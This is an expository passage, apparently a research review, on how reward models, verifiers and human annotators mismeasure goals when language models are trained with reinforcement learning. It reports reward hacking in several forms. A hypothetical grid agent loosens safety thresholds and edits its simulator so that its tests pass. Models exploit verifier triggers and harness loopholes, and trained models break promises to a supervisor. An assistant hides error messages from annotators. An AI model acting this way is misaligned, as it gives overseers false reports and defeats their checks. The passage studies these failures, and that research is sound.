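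In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an agent that knows its environment perfectly and maximises a fixed proxy based on outcomes. They call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set between the value of acting without any information and the much lower value of skilfully pursuing an unrelated goal. An untrained robot falls over and does little harm, but a highly capable one pursuing an arbitrary goal could rearrange the world to suit that goal.

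Their main theorem gives the minimum amount of information about the true reward that the proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe:

bits of information ≥ D ÷ a

D measures how far the safety threshold lies above the value of pursuing an unrelated goal. a is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any single outcome. If a is small, any one safe outcome the designer describes will probably be unattainable, so the proxy has to identify many safe outcomes.

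Marklund and colleagues argue that the amount of information required would be prohibitive. In their example, describing one outcome takes terabytes, and the designer might need millions or billions of these descriptions. But these numbers don't come from the theorem. If the safety threshold is 0.5, the figure for an unrelated goal is 0.001 and *a* is one in a million, the minimum is about four million bits, or half a megabyte. The minimum becomes prohibitive only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare or particular outcomes are extraordinarily hard to reach.

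The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. A second version allows groups of outcomes with equal value. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement could remain just as large in this version, but they assume that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. Real goals may generalise better, because a goal such as "the power stayed on and nobody was hurt" covers an immense number of possible histories, and some of them are probably attainable even if most are not.

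One illustration is an agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when sensor readings cross a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces the number of outages, and changes the simulator so that its code keeps passing. Under human operators, fewer outages presumably meant a healthier grid. After the agent's changes, the number of outages is low even though the risk of a blackout is growing.

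Marklund and colleagues also prove that limited optimisation can help. However little information a proxy is allowed to contain, some proxy and some strength of optimisation together do better than acting without information, provided that some uninformed policies are better than others. They call this Goldilocks' law. It shows that a suitable strength exists, but not how to find it.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives a stopping point for training from an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, a geometric measure of how much they disagree. To set this limit, the designer has to know how good the proxy is. Stopping there is safe if the limit is correct, but it can forgo gains in true reward as well as proxy reward.

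A more capable agent may also make the proxy less valid. Wang and Huang conjecture that agents below some level of capability put all their effort into the task, while agents above it put part of their effort into weakening the evaluation. They argue that further work on the task brings diminishing benefits, while the benefit of manipulation grows with capability. They have not proved that there is a single threshold. If they are right, a designer who tests an instrument on a weak agent and finds no manipulation might learn little about what a stronger agent would do.

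## Which measurement errors a policy learns to exploit

Every verifier makes some mistakes. Experiments with language models suggest that the number of mistakes is a poor guide to whether they matter, so a verifier that judges 95% of answers correctly may not be a safer source of reward than one that judges 80% correctly. What the wrongly rewarded answers have in common, and whether the policy can learn to produce more of them, usually matters more.

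### Two error rates and the learning signal

Suppose a verifier gives a reward of 1 to answers it accepts and 0 to answers it rejects. Its *false positive rate* is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and its *false negative rate* is the share of correct answers that it rejects. If the errors are random, a correct answer earns 1 minus the false negative rate on average, and a wrong answer earns the false positive rate. The difference between them is

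J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

As in CUDA-L1, training usually compares each answer with the average for the same question. If a share p of the answers is correct, the average reward is the false positive rate plus J × p. Subtracting this average leaves

- correct answer: J × (1 − p)
- wrong answer: −J × p

With a perfect verifier, these would be 1 − p and −p. Random errors therefore multiply the learning signal by J. As long as J is positive, training still moves the policy in the right direction.

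For example, a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.2 give a J of 0.7. Correct answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.1. If half the answers are correct, the overall average is 0.45, so correct answers earn 0.35 more than that on average, compared with 0.5 if the reward had no errors.

In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that many algorithms also divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. This makes almost no difference when half the answers are correct. But when only 5% are correct, false positives greatly increase the spread of the rewards, and the signal for a correct answer falls to about 45% of its normal strength instead of 70%. Random errors therefore weaken the signal most on hard questions.

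### Training with random errors

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) predict from theory that accuracy improves if J is positive, drifts if J is zero and gets worse if J is negative. For any positive J, they expect noise to change only the speed of learning, so enough training should lead to the same final accuracy.

Some models can learn from very noisy rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues, who flipped the rewards for 40% of the training questions, so that wrong answers earned 1 and correct answers earned 0. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, compared with 75.85% when no rewards were flipped. The rewards favored correct answers on 60% of the questions and wrong answers on 40%, which gives a J of 0.2. With half the questions flipped, J is zero, and the model learned nothing.

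In the same study, however, another model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed when only 30% of the questions were flipped. J was 0.4, so the theory predicts slower learning but no collapse. J describes only the verifier, not the model.

The benchmark may also partly explain the good result for Qwen. A related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 points from correct ones. It completed 54.6% of the problems when given the first 60% of each, whereas a Llama model completed only 3.8%. It had probably seen many of the problems before, so its score could rise without it learning any mathematics from the reward.

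Random errors can also lower final accuracy. In tests by Rad and colleagues with a J of 0.3, the model finished with a score of 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors. Longer training might have closed these gaps, but not if the designer penalises the policy for moving away from the base policy. Noise weakens the learning signal but not the penalty, so the policy ends up closer to the base policy.

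### Errors with a trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied verifier errors that depend on what the answer looks like. They trained two language models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A computer can check these sums exactly, so the researchers could add any error to the verifier and still track the true accuracy. They trained each model for 500 steps, with 64 new questions per step and four answers per question.

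Some of the faulty verifiers made random errors. Others had a *trigger*, a feature of the answer that caused the error. The table shows the percentage of new questions answered correctly after training.

| Verifier used in training | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Accurate | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
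| Rejects correct answers that contain a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The last two verifiers differ by a single word but had very different effects. Under the "Certainly" verifier, the models learned to begin with that word and then did the arithmetic mostly correctly. Once nearly every answer contained the word, nearly every answer earned a reward of 1, so the algorithm had no differences between answers to the same question to compare, and accuracy stopped improving. Under the "python" verifier, the models wrote something that looked like computer code, followed by an invented result. Training reinforced this whole way of answering, and the models lost the ability to do the sums. The same pattern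 appeared in three repetitions and in a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo.

False negatives did much less harm. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer that a language detector classified as English. At first this excluded nearly all correct answers, but then Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive English words that confused the detector. Both then learned arithmetic, though later than usual. Accuracy counted only the final number, so these results would still not have satisfied a designer who wanted answers in English. Gupta and Joshi find that rule-based checkers tend to reject correct answers, whereas language models acting as judges more often accept wrong ones.

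Ranking these verifiers by J before training would have put them in the wrong order. J was close to zero for the verifier that rejected English, which suggests that the models would learn almost nothing. It was close to 1 for the "python" verifier, which initially accepted very few wrong answers. Both error rates changed because the policy changed.

Reducing a verifier's errors can make the trained model less accurate. Egashira and colleagues took the verifier that accepted near misses and removed half of its accepted range, so that it accepted near misses only above the correct value or only below it. The verifier made fewer errors, but the trained models were less accurate, especially OLMo. Errors on both sides had roughly balanced each other, while one-sided errors probably taught the models to overestimate or underestimate.

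An error can also be hard to trigger. When the verifier accepted wrong answers whose length fell within a set range, the models usually failed to exploit the error, and false positives mostly stayed below 30%. They exploited it more successfully when the range was wide or close to the length of ordinary correct answers.

### Predicting which triggers spread

To find out why some triggers are worse than others, Egashira and colleagues defined a trigger's *conditional advantage* as how far above or below average the answers containing it scored before training, in standard deviations, when graded by the accurate verifier. Suppose 20% of all answers are correct, so the standard deviation is 0.4. If 30% of the answers containing a certain phrase are correct, its conditional advantage is about (0.3 − 0.2) ÷ 0.4, or 0.25.

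They then trained 51 copies of OLMo, each with a verifier that accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. Each phrase had appeared in 5% to 15% of the original answers. The table lists four of the phrases.

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Product | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.033 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.011 | 0.72 |
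| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | −0.008 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | −0.017 | 0.02 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau, since the model learned them along with correct arithmetic. The common phrase with a negative conditional advantage, "reason step by", led to collapse. It came from the instructions, and the model ended up repeating the instructions instead of solving the problem. The rarer phrase "let me verify" disappeared during training and did no noticeable harm.

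Gupta and Joshi summarise these results by saying that the loss of accuracy follows the product of conditional advantage and initial frequency. There is a theoretical reason to multiply the two. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) show that the spread of any trait during training obeys the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. For a phrase that an answer either contains or doesn't, the equation reduces to

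change in frequency = frequency × (average growth factor − 1)

An update multiplies an answer's probability by its growth factor, so a phrase that never occurs can't spread. The growth factor here is averaged over the answers containing the phrase. If an answer's growth factor rises in proportion to its advantage, the phrase spreads at a rate proportional to its frequency times the average advantage of those answers.

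However, the product in the table doesn't predict the damage very well. As it falls from 0.033 to −0.017, the final reward rises from 0.68 to 0.89 and then drops to 0.02. Egashira and colleagues treat frequency and conditional advantage as two separate factors, which fits the table better. The sign of the conditional advantage indicates whether the behaviour is compatible with doing the task, and the frequency indicates whether the policy is likely to learn a harmful behaviour.

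The theory also doesn't explain why "let me verify" disappeared. Conditional advantage uses the accurate verifier, but the model was trained with the faulty one, which gave full reward to every answer containing the phrase. Those answers could never score below the average for their question, so the phrase should have spread. Perhaps correct answers without the phrase spread faster, because an update that favours one correct answer also makes similar answers more likely.

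Exploitation also depended on how reliably the trigger worked. When the "python" verifier accepted wrong answers containing the word only half the time, the models didn't exploit it, and training was only slightly slower than with an accurate verifier. At 80%, the Qwen model began to collapse but started to recover after about 100 steps. Gupta and Joshi attribute the result at 50% to a conditional advantage that was too low, but conditional advantage doesn't depend on how often the faulty verifier rewards the trigger. Average rewards offer a more convincing explanation. Invented code output earned about 0.5 at 50% and 0.8 at 80%, whereas correct arithmetic could eventually earn about 0.86, so only a trigger that always worked earned more than learning to do the sums. At the start, when the models got about a fifth of the sums right, even 0.5 was more than they earned from arithmetic, but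 the behaviour was presumably too rare for training to reinforce it before accuracy improved.

The base policy matters just as much. The same faulty verifier that ruined another policy did not harm Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions. This model never wrote "python" during training and learned as well as it did with an accurate verifier.

### Wrong programs that pass a real test suite

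Egashira and colleagues invented their triggers, but Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors that occur naturally in MBPP, a widely used set of short Python programming tasks. MBPP has about three tests per task, and a later project, MBPP+, added about a hundred more for each. Zhang trained a small model on 250 tasks, using only the original tests for the reward in five runs and only the extra tests in another five. Zhang also used the extra tests to score both groups on new tasks, having decided in advance that a difference of less than 1.5 percentage points on those tasks would count as no meaningful harm.

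The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. But on new tasks, the models trained with them scored only 0.20 points lower than the others, with a statistical upper limit of 0.75 points on the gap. Two other small models gave similar results.

Some of the apparent false positives were due to faults in the extra tests, but Zhang examined all 2,821 in the main experiment and confirmed that about 48% were incorrect programs. The original tests therefore gave a substantial amount of reward to programs with real bugs.

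These errors are systematic, because the same wrong program passes the same weak tests every time. But the share of false positives hardly changed during training, and the untrained models had already made the same mistakes. In the largest category, all 55 wrong programs were different. A mistake that passes the tests for one task probably earns no reward on the next, so there was no mistake shared across tasks for training to reinforce.

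Zhang could predict before training which tasks would produce the most false reward. For each task, Zhang sampled 16 programs and measured how often they passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This rate had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the amount of false reward during training. The rate indicates which tasks have weak tests, but weak tests did little damage in this experiment.

Results can be much worse when one trick works on every task, as hiding work from the GPU timer did. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a model with a test harness that had three deliberate weaknesses. One let a program return an object that compares as equal to anything. The pass rate in this harness rose to 0.86, while the pass rate in a complete set of tests peaked at 0.49 and then fell to 0.12. Their main model had 14 billion parameters,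 compared with 1.5 billion for Zhang's, so greater capability may explain part of the difference in results. Zhang's runs were also short, at 400 steps, although false positives didn't increase when training continued for twice as long.

### Comparing faulty verifiers with an exact one

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, compared a wider range of errors on a task where they could calculate the true reward exactly. In the task, a set of rules allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool involved. The model must explain the decision by naming the features that caused it. Since there are only 124,416 possible situations, a computer can work out which features matter in each. The true reward is higher when the explanation includes those features and leaves out the rest.

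The researchers made faulty versions of this verifier and, before training, measured the *selection error* of each, which is the probability that the verifier prefers the worse of two explanations. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with each verifier. The true reward was 0.731 before training. Where the table lists two results, they come from separate runs.

| Verifier | Selection error | True reward after training |
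|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only whether the named features are enough to settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only whether the explanation includes the relevant features | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads 30% of features at random | 0.308 | 0.641 |
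| Uses rules with one rule missing | 0.02–0.04 | 0.875, 0.840 |

The second and third verifiers never penalise an explanation for naming too many features, so the model learned to pad its explanations, in one case naming eight features when three were enough. With the second verifier, the measured reward reached 0.940 on new cases while the true reward fell to 0.667. This is construct underrepresentation, because the verifier doesn't measure precision. The verifier that checked only the decision underrepresents the goal even more, but the model couldn't gain anything by exploiting it. Nearly every answer already had the right decision, so 137 of the 150 steps provided no learning signal.

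A verifier with a missing rule scored explanations far below their true reward but ranked them almost correctly. The low scores did no harm because training only compares answers with one another.

When the verifier misread 15% or 30% of the features at random, the model ended up worse than it had started, rather than just learning more slowly. With ten features, a 15% error rate affects about 80% of explanations. The formula that combines the features into a score is also nonlinear, so random errors in individual features may not average out in the reward.

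Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that verifiers that overrate explanations do more damage than those that underrate them. They estimate that overrating does 2.3 times as much damage for the same selection error, after adjusting for the share of steps that provided a learning signal. Without this adjustment, the difference is hard to see. The verifier that checked only for relevant features and the one that misread 15% of features had similar selection errors and similar final true rewards, but the first did this damage even though half of its steps provided no signal.

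A second implementation of the experiment supports the direction of these effects better than their size. The verifier that encouraged padding lowered the true reward in all ten new runs, but by only 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.22 in the original experiment. The researchers tested several explanations for the difference, including numerical precision and the number of trainable parameters, but none accounted for it.

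### Models that follow the grader

Each of these errors is specific to a particular verifier. A model that trains with many verifiers could also learn a more general strategy of working out what the current grader rewards and doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this *reward-seeking*. It differs from reward hacking, because a model may hack a reward out of habit, such as by skipping difficult tests, without reasoning about the grader, and a reward-seeking model may behave well because the grader rewards good behaviour.

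To measure reward-seeking, the researchers made two copies of a model and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. The first copy's documents stated that graders prefer one style of code and the company's leadership prefers another, while the second copy's stated the reverse. The *grader gap* is the difference between the copies in how often they use a style. If the first copy uses the style its grader prefers in 70% of programs and the second copy uses that style in 30%, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. The documents have to put the grader in conflict with someone else, because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that users like it too.

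Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four stages in the training of OpenAI's o3 model, using versions without safety training. The grader gap, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew during training. Gaps between other parties, such as users and the company's leadership, changed much less.

The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), describes an honesty test in which the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but then needs it to finish its task. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

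| Stage of training | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

After training on the documents, the late version became honest when the grader appeared to reward honesty. The documents didn't make it dishonest, since it had broken the promise about as often before training on them. The early version was much less sensitive to what the grader appeared to reward.

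This is good evidence that reward-seeking increased during one training run of one model, although the size of the increase varied between tests. To check the method, the researchers trained three other models, each to please a known party. The method usually identified the right party, but for the model trained to please users, it slightly favoured the grader in three of four tests. A constant bias like this could exaggerate the grader gap at every stage, but it wouldn't easily explain why the gap grew.

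A mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that training on more varied tasks makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. If so, the initial frequency of an exploit may become a weaker predictor of whether the policy learns it. A model that reasons about its grader could work out that writing "python" earns a reward before it has ever done so by chance.

### Errors that help training

An inaccurate reward can also train a policy faster than the true reward would. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove this for a simple type of policy. In the most basic version of their model, training changes the score that determines an answer's probability at a rate of

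probability of the answer × (its reward − average reward)

Policy-gradient training favours answers that are already common, because the push towards an answer is its probability multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the average. Suppose a model gives a mediocre answer worth 0.5 in 30% of cases and an excellent answer worth 1 in 1% of cases, and its other answers are worth nothing. The average reward is 0.16. The push towards the mediocre answer is 0.30 × (0.5 − 0.16) = 0.102, about twelve times the push towards the excellent one, which is 0.01 × (1 − 0.16) = 0.0084. Shang and colleagues prove that a policy can get stuck near mediocre answers for an arbitrarily long time.

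If the designer wrongly gives the mediocre answer no reward, the average drops to 0.01. The push towards the mediocre answer becomes slightly negative (−0.003), while the push towards the excellent one rises to 0.0099. The reward now measures quality less accurately but trains the model better. For the same reason, partial credit for programs that pass some of their tests can slow training if the model writes partly correct programs much more often than fully correct ones.

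Other errors make almost no difference. If a wrong answer's reward is too high but still below the average, training usually still discourages that answer. An error on a very rare answer also has little effect, which agrees with the results for rare triggers. But the proof covers only a limited amount of training, and the longer the training, the rarer the answer has to be. The theory also assumes a single question and exact updates, so it leaves out what a model discovers by chance when it samples answers.

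These results count against judging a reward only by its accuracy, and they fit Messick's view that validity depends on how people use a score. A designer who deliberately underrates mediocre answers can no longer use the reward to measure their quality, and needs another measure to find out whether training worked. The Oralytics team had such a measure in brushing quality.

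## Learned preference rewards as measuring instruments

When no sensor or test can measure a goal, designers often ask people, called annotators, to compare two behaviours and choose the better one. Researchers then fit a *reward model*, usually a neural network, to those choices so that it can score behaviour nobody has looked at. The resulting reward depends on two measuring instruments: the annotators, whose choices are the readings, and the reward model.

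A reward model is necessary because training takes far more scores than people can provide. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices. Making them took a person less than an hour, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of practice. The same procedure for language models is known as *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). The measurement chain is longer than a sensor's:

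construct → what the annotator sees → choice → fitted reward

### From choices to scores

A choice shows which behaviour someone preferred, but not by how much. Most reward models get from choices to scores through the *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula from 1952:

probability of choosing A over B = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, the same S-shaped curve that Tehrani and colleagues used for speedups. Two behaviours with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If their rewards differ by 1, the one with the higher reward has a 73% chance, and if they differ by 2, it has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible.

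The formula assumes that each behaviour has a single value on a scale that all annotators share, and that only the difference in value affects the choice. So if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A must beat C 88% of the time. But according to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, because different qualities matter in different comparisons. Pairwise comparisons also can't identify hidden groups of annotators with different tastes; that would take rankings of three or more answers.

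A close vote is ambiguous too. Annotators may split evenly because two answers are equally good, or because one has a serious flaw that is hard to notice. The Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as a small difference in reward. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, separates them by writing

log odds of choosing A over B = default + attention × (value of A − value of B)

where the default covers influences such as the order of the answers, and attention is how strongly the real difference affects the choice.

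If annotators notice some differences more easily than others, a reward model can rank answers in the wrong order even when the majority is right about every pair. Suppose A is the best answer and C the worst. Annotators choose A over B 60% of the time and A over C 60% of the time, because A's advantage is hard to see. They choose B over C 88% of the time, perhaps because B and C have the same layout, which makes C's fault easy to spot. If every pair comes up equally often, the fitted model ranks the answers by their total wins. A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 64%, so B gets the higher reward, and collecting more votes would only make this wrong order more certain.

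This kind of inconsistency can be detected because, under the formula, the log odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must add up to zero. Here they add up to about 2. In votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from language models, Xing found departures from zero that were too large to be sampling noise. However, the test misses any bias that raises an answer's score by the same amount in every comparison. If annotators favour a familiar format in this way, their choices still fit the formula perfectly, and the reward model learns to reward the format.

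### Answers without preferences

The formula also assumes that annotators have preferences to report. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people often answer questions they have no opinion on, and may answer differently a few months later. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for the same problem in two data sets. In PRISM, people rated answers from language models, and in PluriHarms, they rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100.

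In PRISM, the researchers found 44 cases where an annotator rated exactly the same answer to the same prompt more than once, with ratings at least 15 points apart. They sorted these cases into four categories.

| Category | Explanation | Example | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator had no preference but had to answer. | A greeting in reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100. | 57% |
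| Constructed preference | The annotator formed a judgement on the spot, and different considerations came to mind each time. | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54. | 32% |
| Measurement artefact | The annotator misread or misunderstood the task. | An answer that only repeated the prompt got 47 and 1. | 9% |
| Genuine preference | The annotator had a real but unsettled view. | An answer agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person got 63 and 85. | 2% |

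These shares describe only cases with large differences, so they don't show how common each category is among all ratings. The researchers also used the content of an exchange to tell non-attitudes from constructed preferences, so their finding that all inconsistencies on generic content were non-attitudes follows largely from their definitions.

PluriHarms, by Ghafouri and colleagues, compared each annotator's ratings of prompts that had the same meaning but different wording. The two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 comparisons. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a rephrased version. The paper also reports that 35.7% of ratings for similar prompts differed by at least 15 points. This is weaker evidence of inconsistency, because more than half of those comparisons involved prompts that the researchers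 expected to differ in harmfulness.

The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half. Filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

The abstract also says that filtering shifts mean ratings by over 13 points, but 13.19 points is the gap between the two halves of the raters. If both halves rated equally many prompts, removing one would move the overall mean by about half that much. Part of the gap may also come from the scale itself, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so designers couldn't easily screen for it when recruiting. It is still unknown whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

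Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many annotations are sound, particularly when one answer is clearly better than the other. Their evidence comes from ratings, whereas reward models usually learn from choices between answers. Someone who gives a greeting 10 points one day and 100 another might still reliably prefer a polite reply to a rude one. Annotations are probably least sound for contested judgements, such as whether an answer is harmful or politically neutral.

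*Measurement invariance* means that a question measures the same thing in everyone who answers it. It fails if one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. This failure may not show up as inconsistency, because each annotator can apply their own meaning consistently. Their disagreement then looks like a difference in values, although they are judging different constructs.

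Researchers often check annotations by measuring how well annotators agree, but the meaning of agreement depends on the annotators' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles: applying the designers' judgement to new cases, providing evidence about some fact, or deciding on behalf of the public. Agreement is a good sign if the question is whether an answer is true or follows company policy. If the annotators represent a divided public, high agreement may only mean that the sample was too uniform.

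Annotators can also agree because they share an error. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that prolonged work under distressing conditions could change which answers annotators reward. People working under the same conditions might shift in the same direction, making the error systematic. This is so far a hypothesis with proposed tests, and most public evidence of strain among such workers comes from content moderation, not from comparing answers.

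### People judge only what they see

What annotators can see limits how well they can judge behaviour, just as a sensor's position limits its readings. In another of the 2017 experiments, a robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on video. A reward model that reproduced the annotators' choices perfectly would still have rewarded this. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped annotators judge depth.

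*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses such cases mathematically. In the paper's model, the annotator sees part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and judges the behaviour by its average value under that belief. Standard training assumes the annotator saw everything, so the reward model learns this apparent value instead of the true one.

In one of their examples, an AI assistant installs software and can hide error messages from the annotator, who sees only a log. Suppose a successful installation is worth 10, a reported failure −5, and a hidden failure −8 because hidden failures are harder to fix later. If installation succeeds half the time, reporting errors is worth 2.5 on average and hiding them is worth 1.

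After a hidden failure, the log contains no message, so the annotator may think that the assistant never attempted the installation, which is worth 0. If the annotator suspects a hidden failure with probability p, the empty log appears to be worth −8p on average. Hiding errors then has an average apparent value of 5 − 4p, which is higher than 2.5 when p is below 0.625, so training would favour hiding errors unless the annotator's suspicion reached that level. In a simulation of their own version of this example, Lang and colleagues found that the policy switched from hiding errors to reporting them at exactly the predicted point.

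Their main theorem rests on a decomposition like the one for a sensor's systematic error:

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

If training produces a policy with a higher apparent value but a lower true value than the best policy, the annotator either overestimates the trained policy more than the best one or underestimates it less. Lang and colleagues call greater overestimation *deceptive inflation*, a term that does not require the policy to intend to deceive. They call reduced underestimation *overjustification*, in which the policy sacrifices value to make a better impression. For example, if a successful installation normally produces no message, a suspicious annotator may assume that the assistant skipped it. The trained assistant then prints a long log that the annotator would rather not read.

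One remedy is to include the annotator's limited view in the reward model. In four small tests, ordinary training never found the best policy, while training with a correct model of the annotator's beliefs found it three times, once apparently by luck. In practice, nobody knows these beliefs precisely, and sometimes knowing them isn't enough. For example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant had switched off error messages, so the annotator's choices can't show how differently they would value the two cases.

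### Errors in the fitted model

Even if annotators saw everything and had stable preferences, the reward model could still reproduce their judgements incorrectly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, isolated this source of error by replacing the annotators with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treating its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers without noise, trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, and then optimised policies against the smaller models.

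The true reward first rose and then fell, although the smaller models' scores kept rising. This pattern is called *overoptimisation*. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, these formulas fitted the true reward well:

- choosing the best of n answers: d × (α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d × (α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. For best-of-n selection, the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The formula, derived from experiments with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

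Independent, normally distributed noise in the reward model can't explain the fall. If the true reward and the noise have equal variance, for example, half of any increase in the score is real on average, so the true reward keeps rising. The reward models must therefore have made other errors, whose effect grew as the policy moved away from the base policy. Larger reward models and more data raised the true reward that optimisation could reach, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

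Some newer methods train the policy directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when judgements by the language model GPT-4 are used in place of the true reward.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on how much true reward anyone can gain from M comparisons:

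gain ≤ s × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here s is the standard deviation of the true reward, K is the permitted KL divergence, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the base policy can't raise this limit. More data raises it, but very slowly. If p is 1, doubling the limit for 1,000 comparisons would take about eight trillion.

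The derivation assumes that a comparison gives no information about answers outside it, but real reward models generalise to new answers. Even so, the predicted relationship fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons very well. In these experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model provided the true reward, and the fitted models had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

Reward models make many more errors when tested against real people's preferences. *DualEval* (2026) reports that, excluding ties, a publicly available model correctly predicted which answer a person had preferred 57% of the time for coding and 71% for mathematics, while a proprietary one did so 74% and 88% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, but even a perfect reward model would miss some choices because people's choices vary.

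### Grading against a rubric

Many developers now use a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular question. One criterion might be that the answer mentions a drug's main side effect. A language model checks each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that it marks as met. A rubric makes the construct more explicit than a general preference does, but the designer has to write down everything that matters, and the grading model has to recognise it in the answer.

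Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested both requirements on medical and scientific questions. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model using either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models checked the grading but was not used in training. The table gives the main results.

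| Measure | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements before training that credited a criterion the panel rejected | medicine 10.3%, science 19.8% | medicine 4.8%, science 5.5% |
| Newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected | medicine 39%, rising to 65%; science 63%, rising to 75% | medicine 15–21%, science 19–28%, with no upward trend |
| Change in overall quality, judged without the rubric on a seven-point scale | medicine −2.26, science −1.65 | medicine −0.95, science −0.31 |

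The first row covers all judgements, while the second covers only criteria that the grader had not credited at the previous check, 25 training steps earlier. The second row therefore shows what the policy was learning at the time. With the weak grader, most of the policy's new rewards eventually came from criteria it had not met.

The two graders made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, although the weak one made about seven times as many. They credited criteria that an answer only partly met, inferred statements that the answer did not contain, and accepted a related topic in place of the required one.

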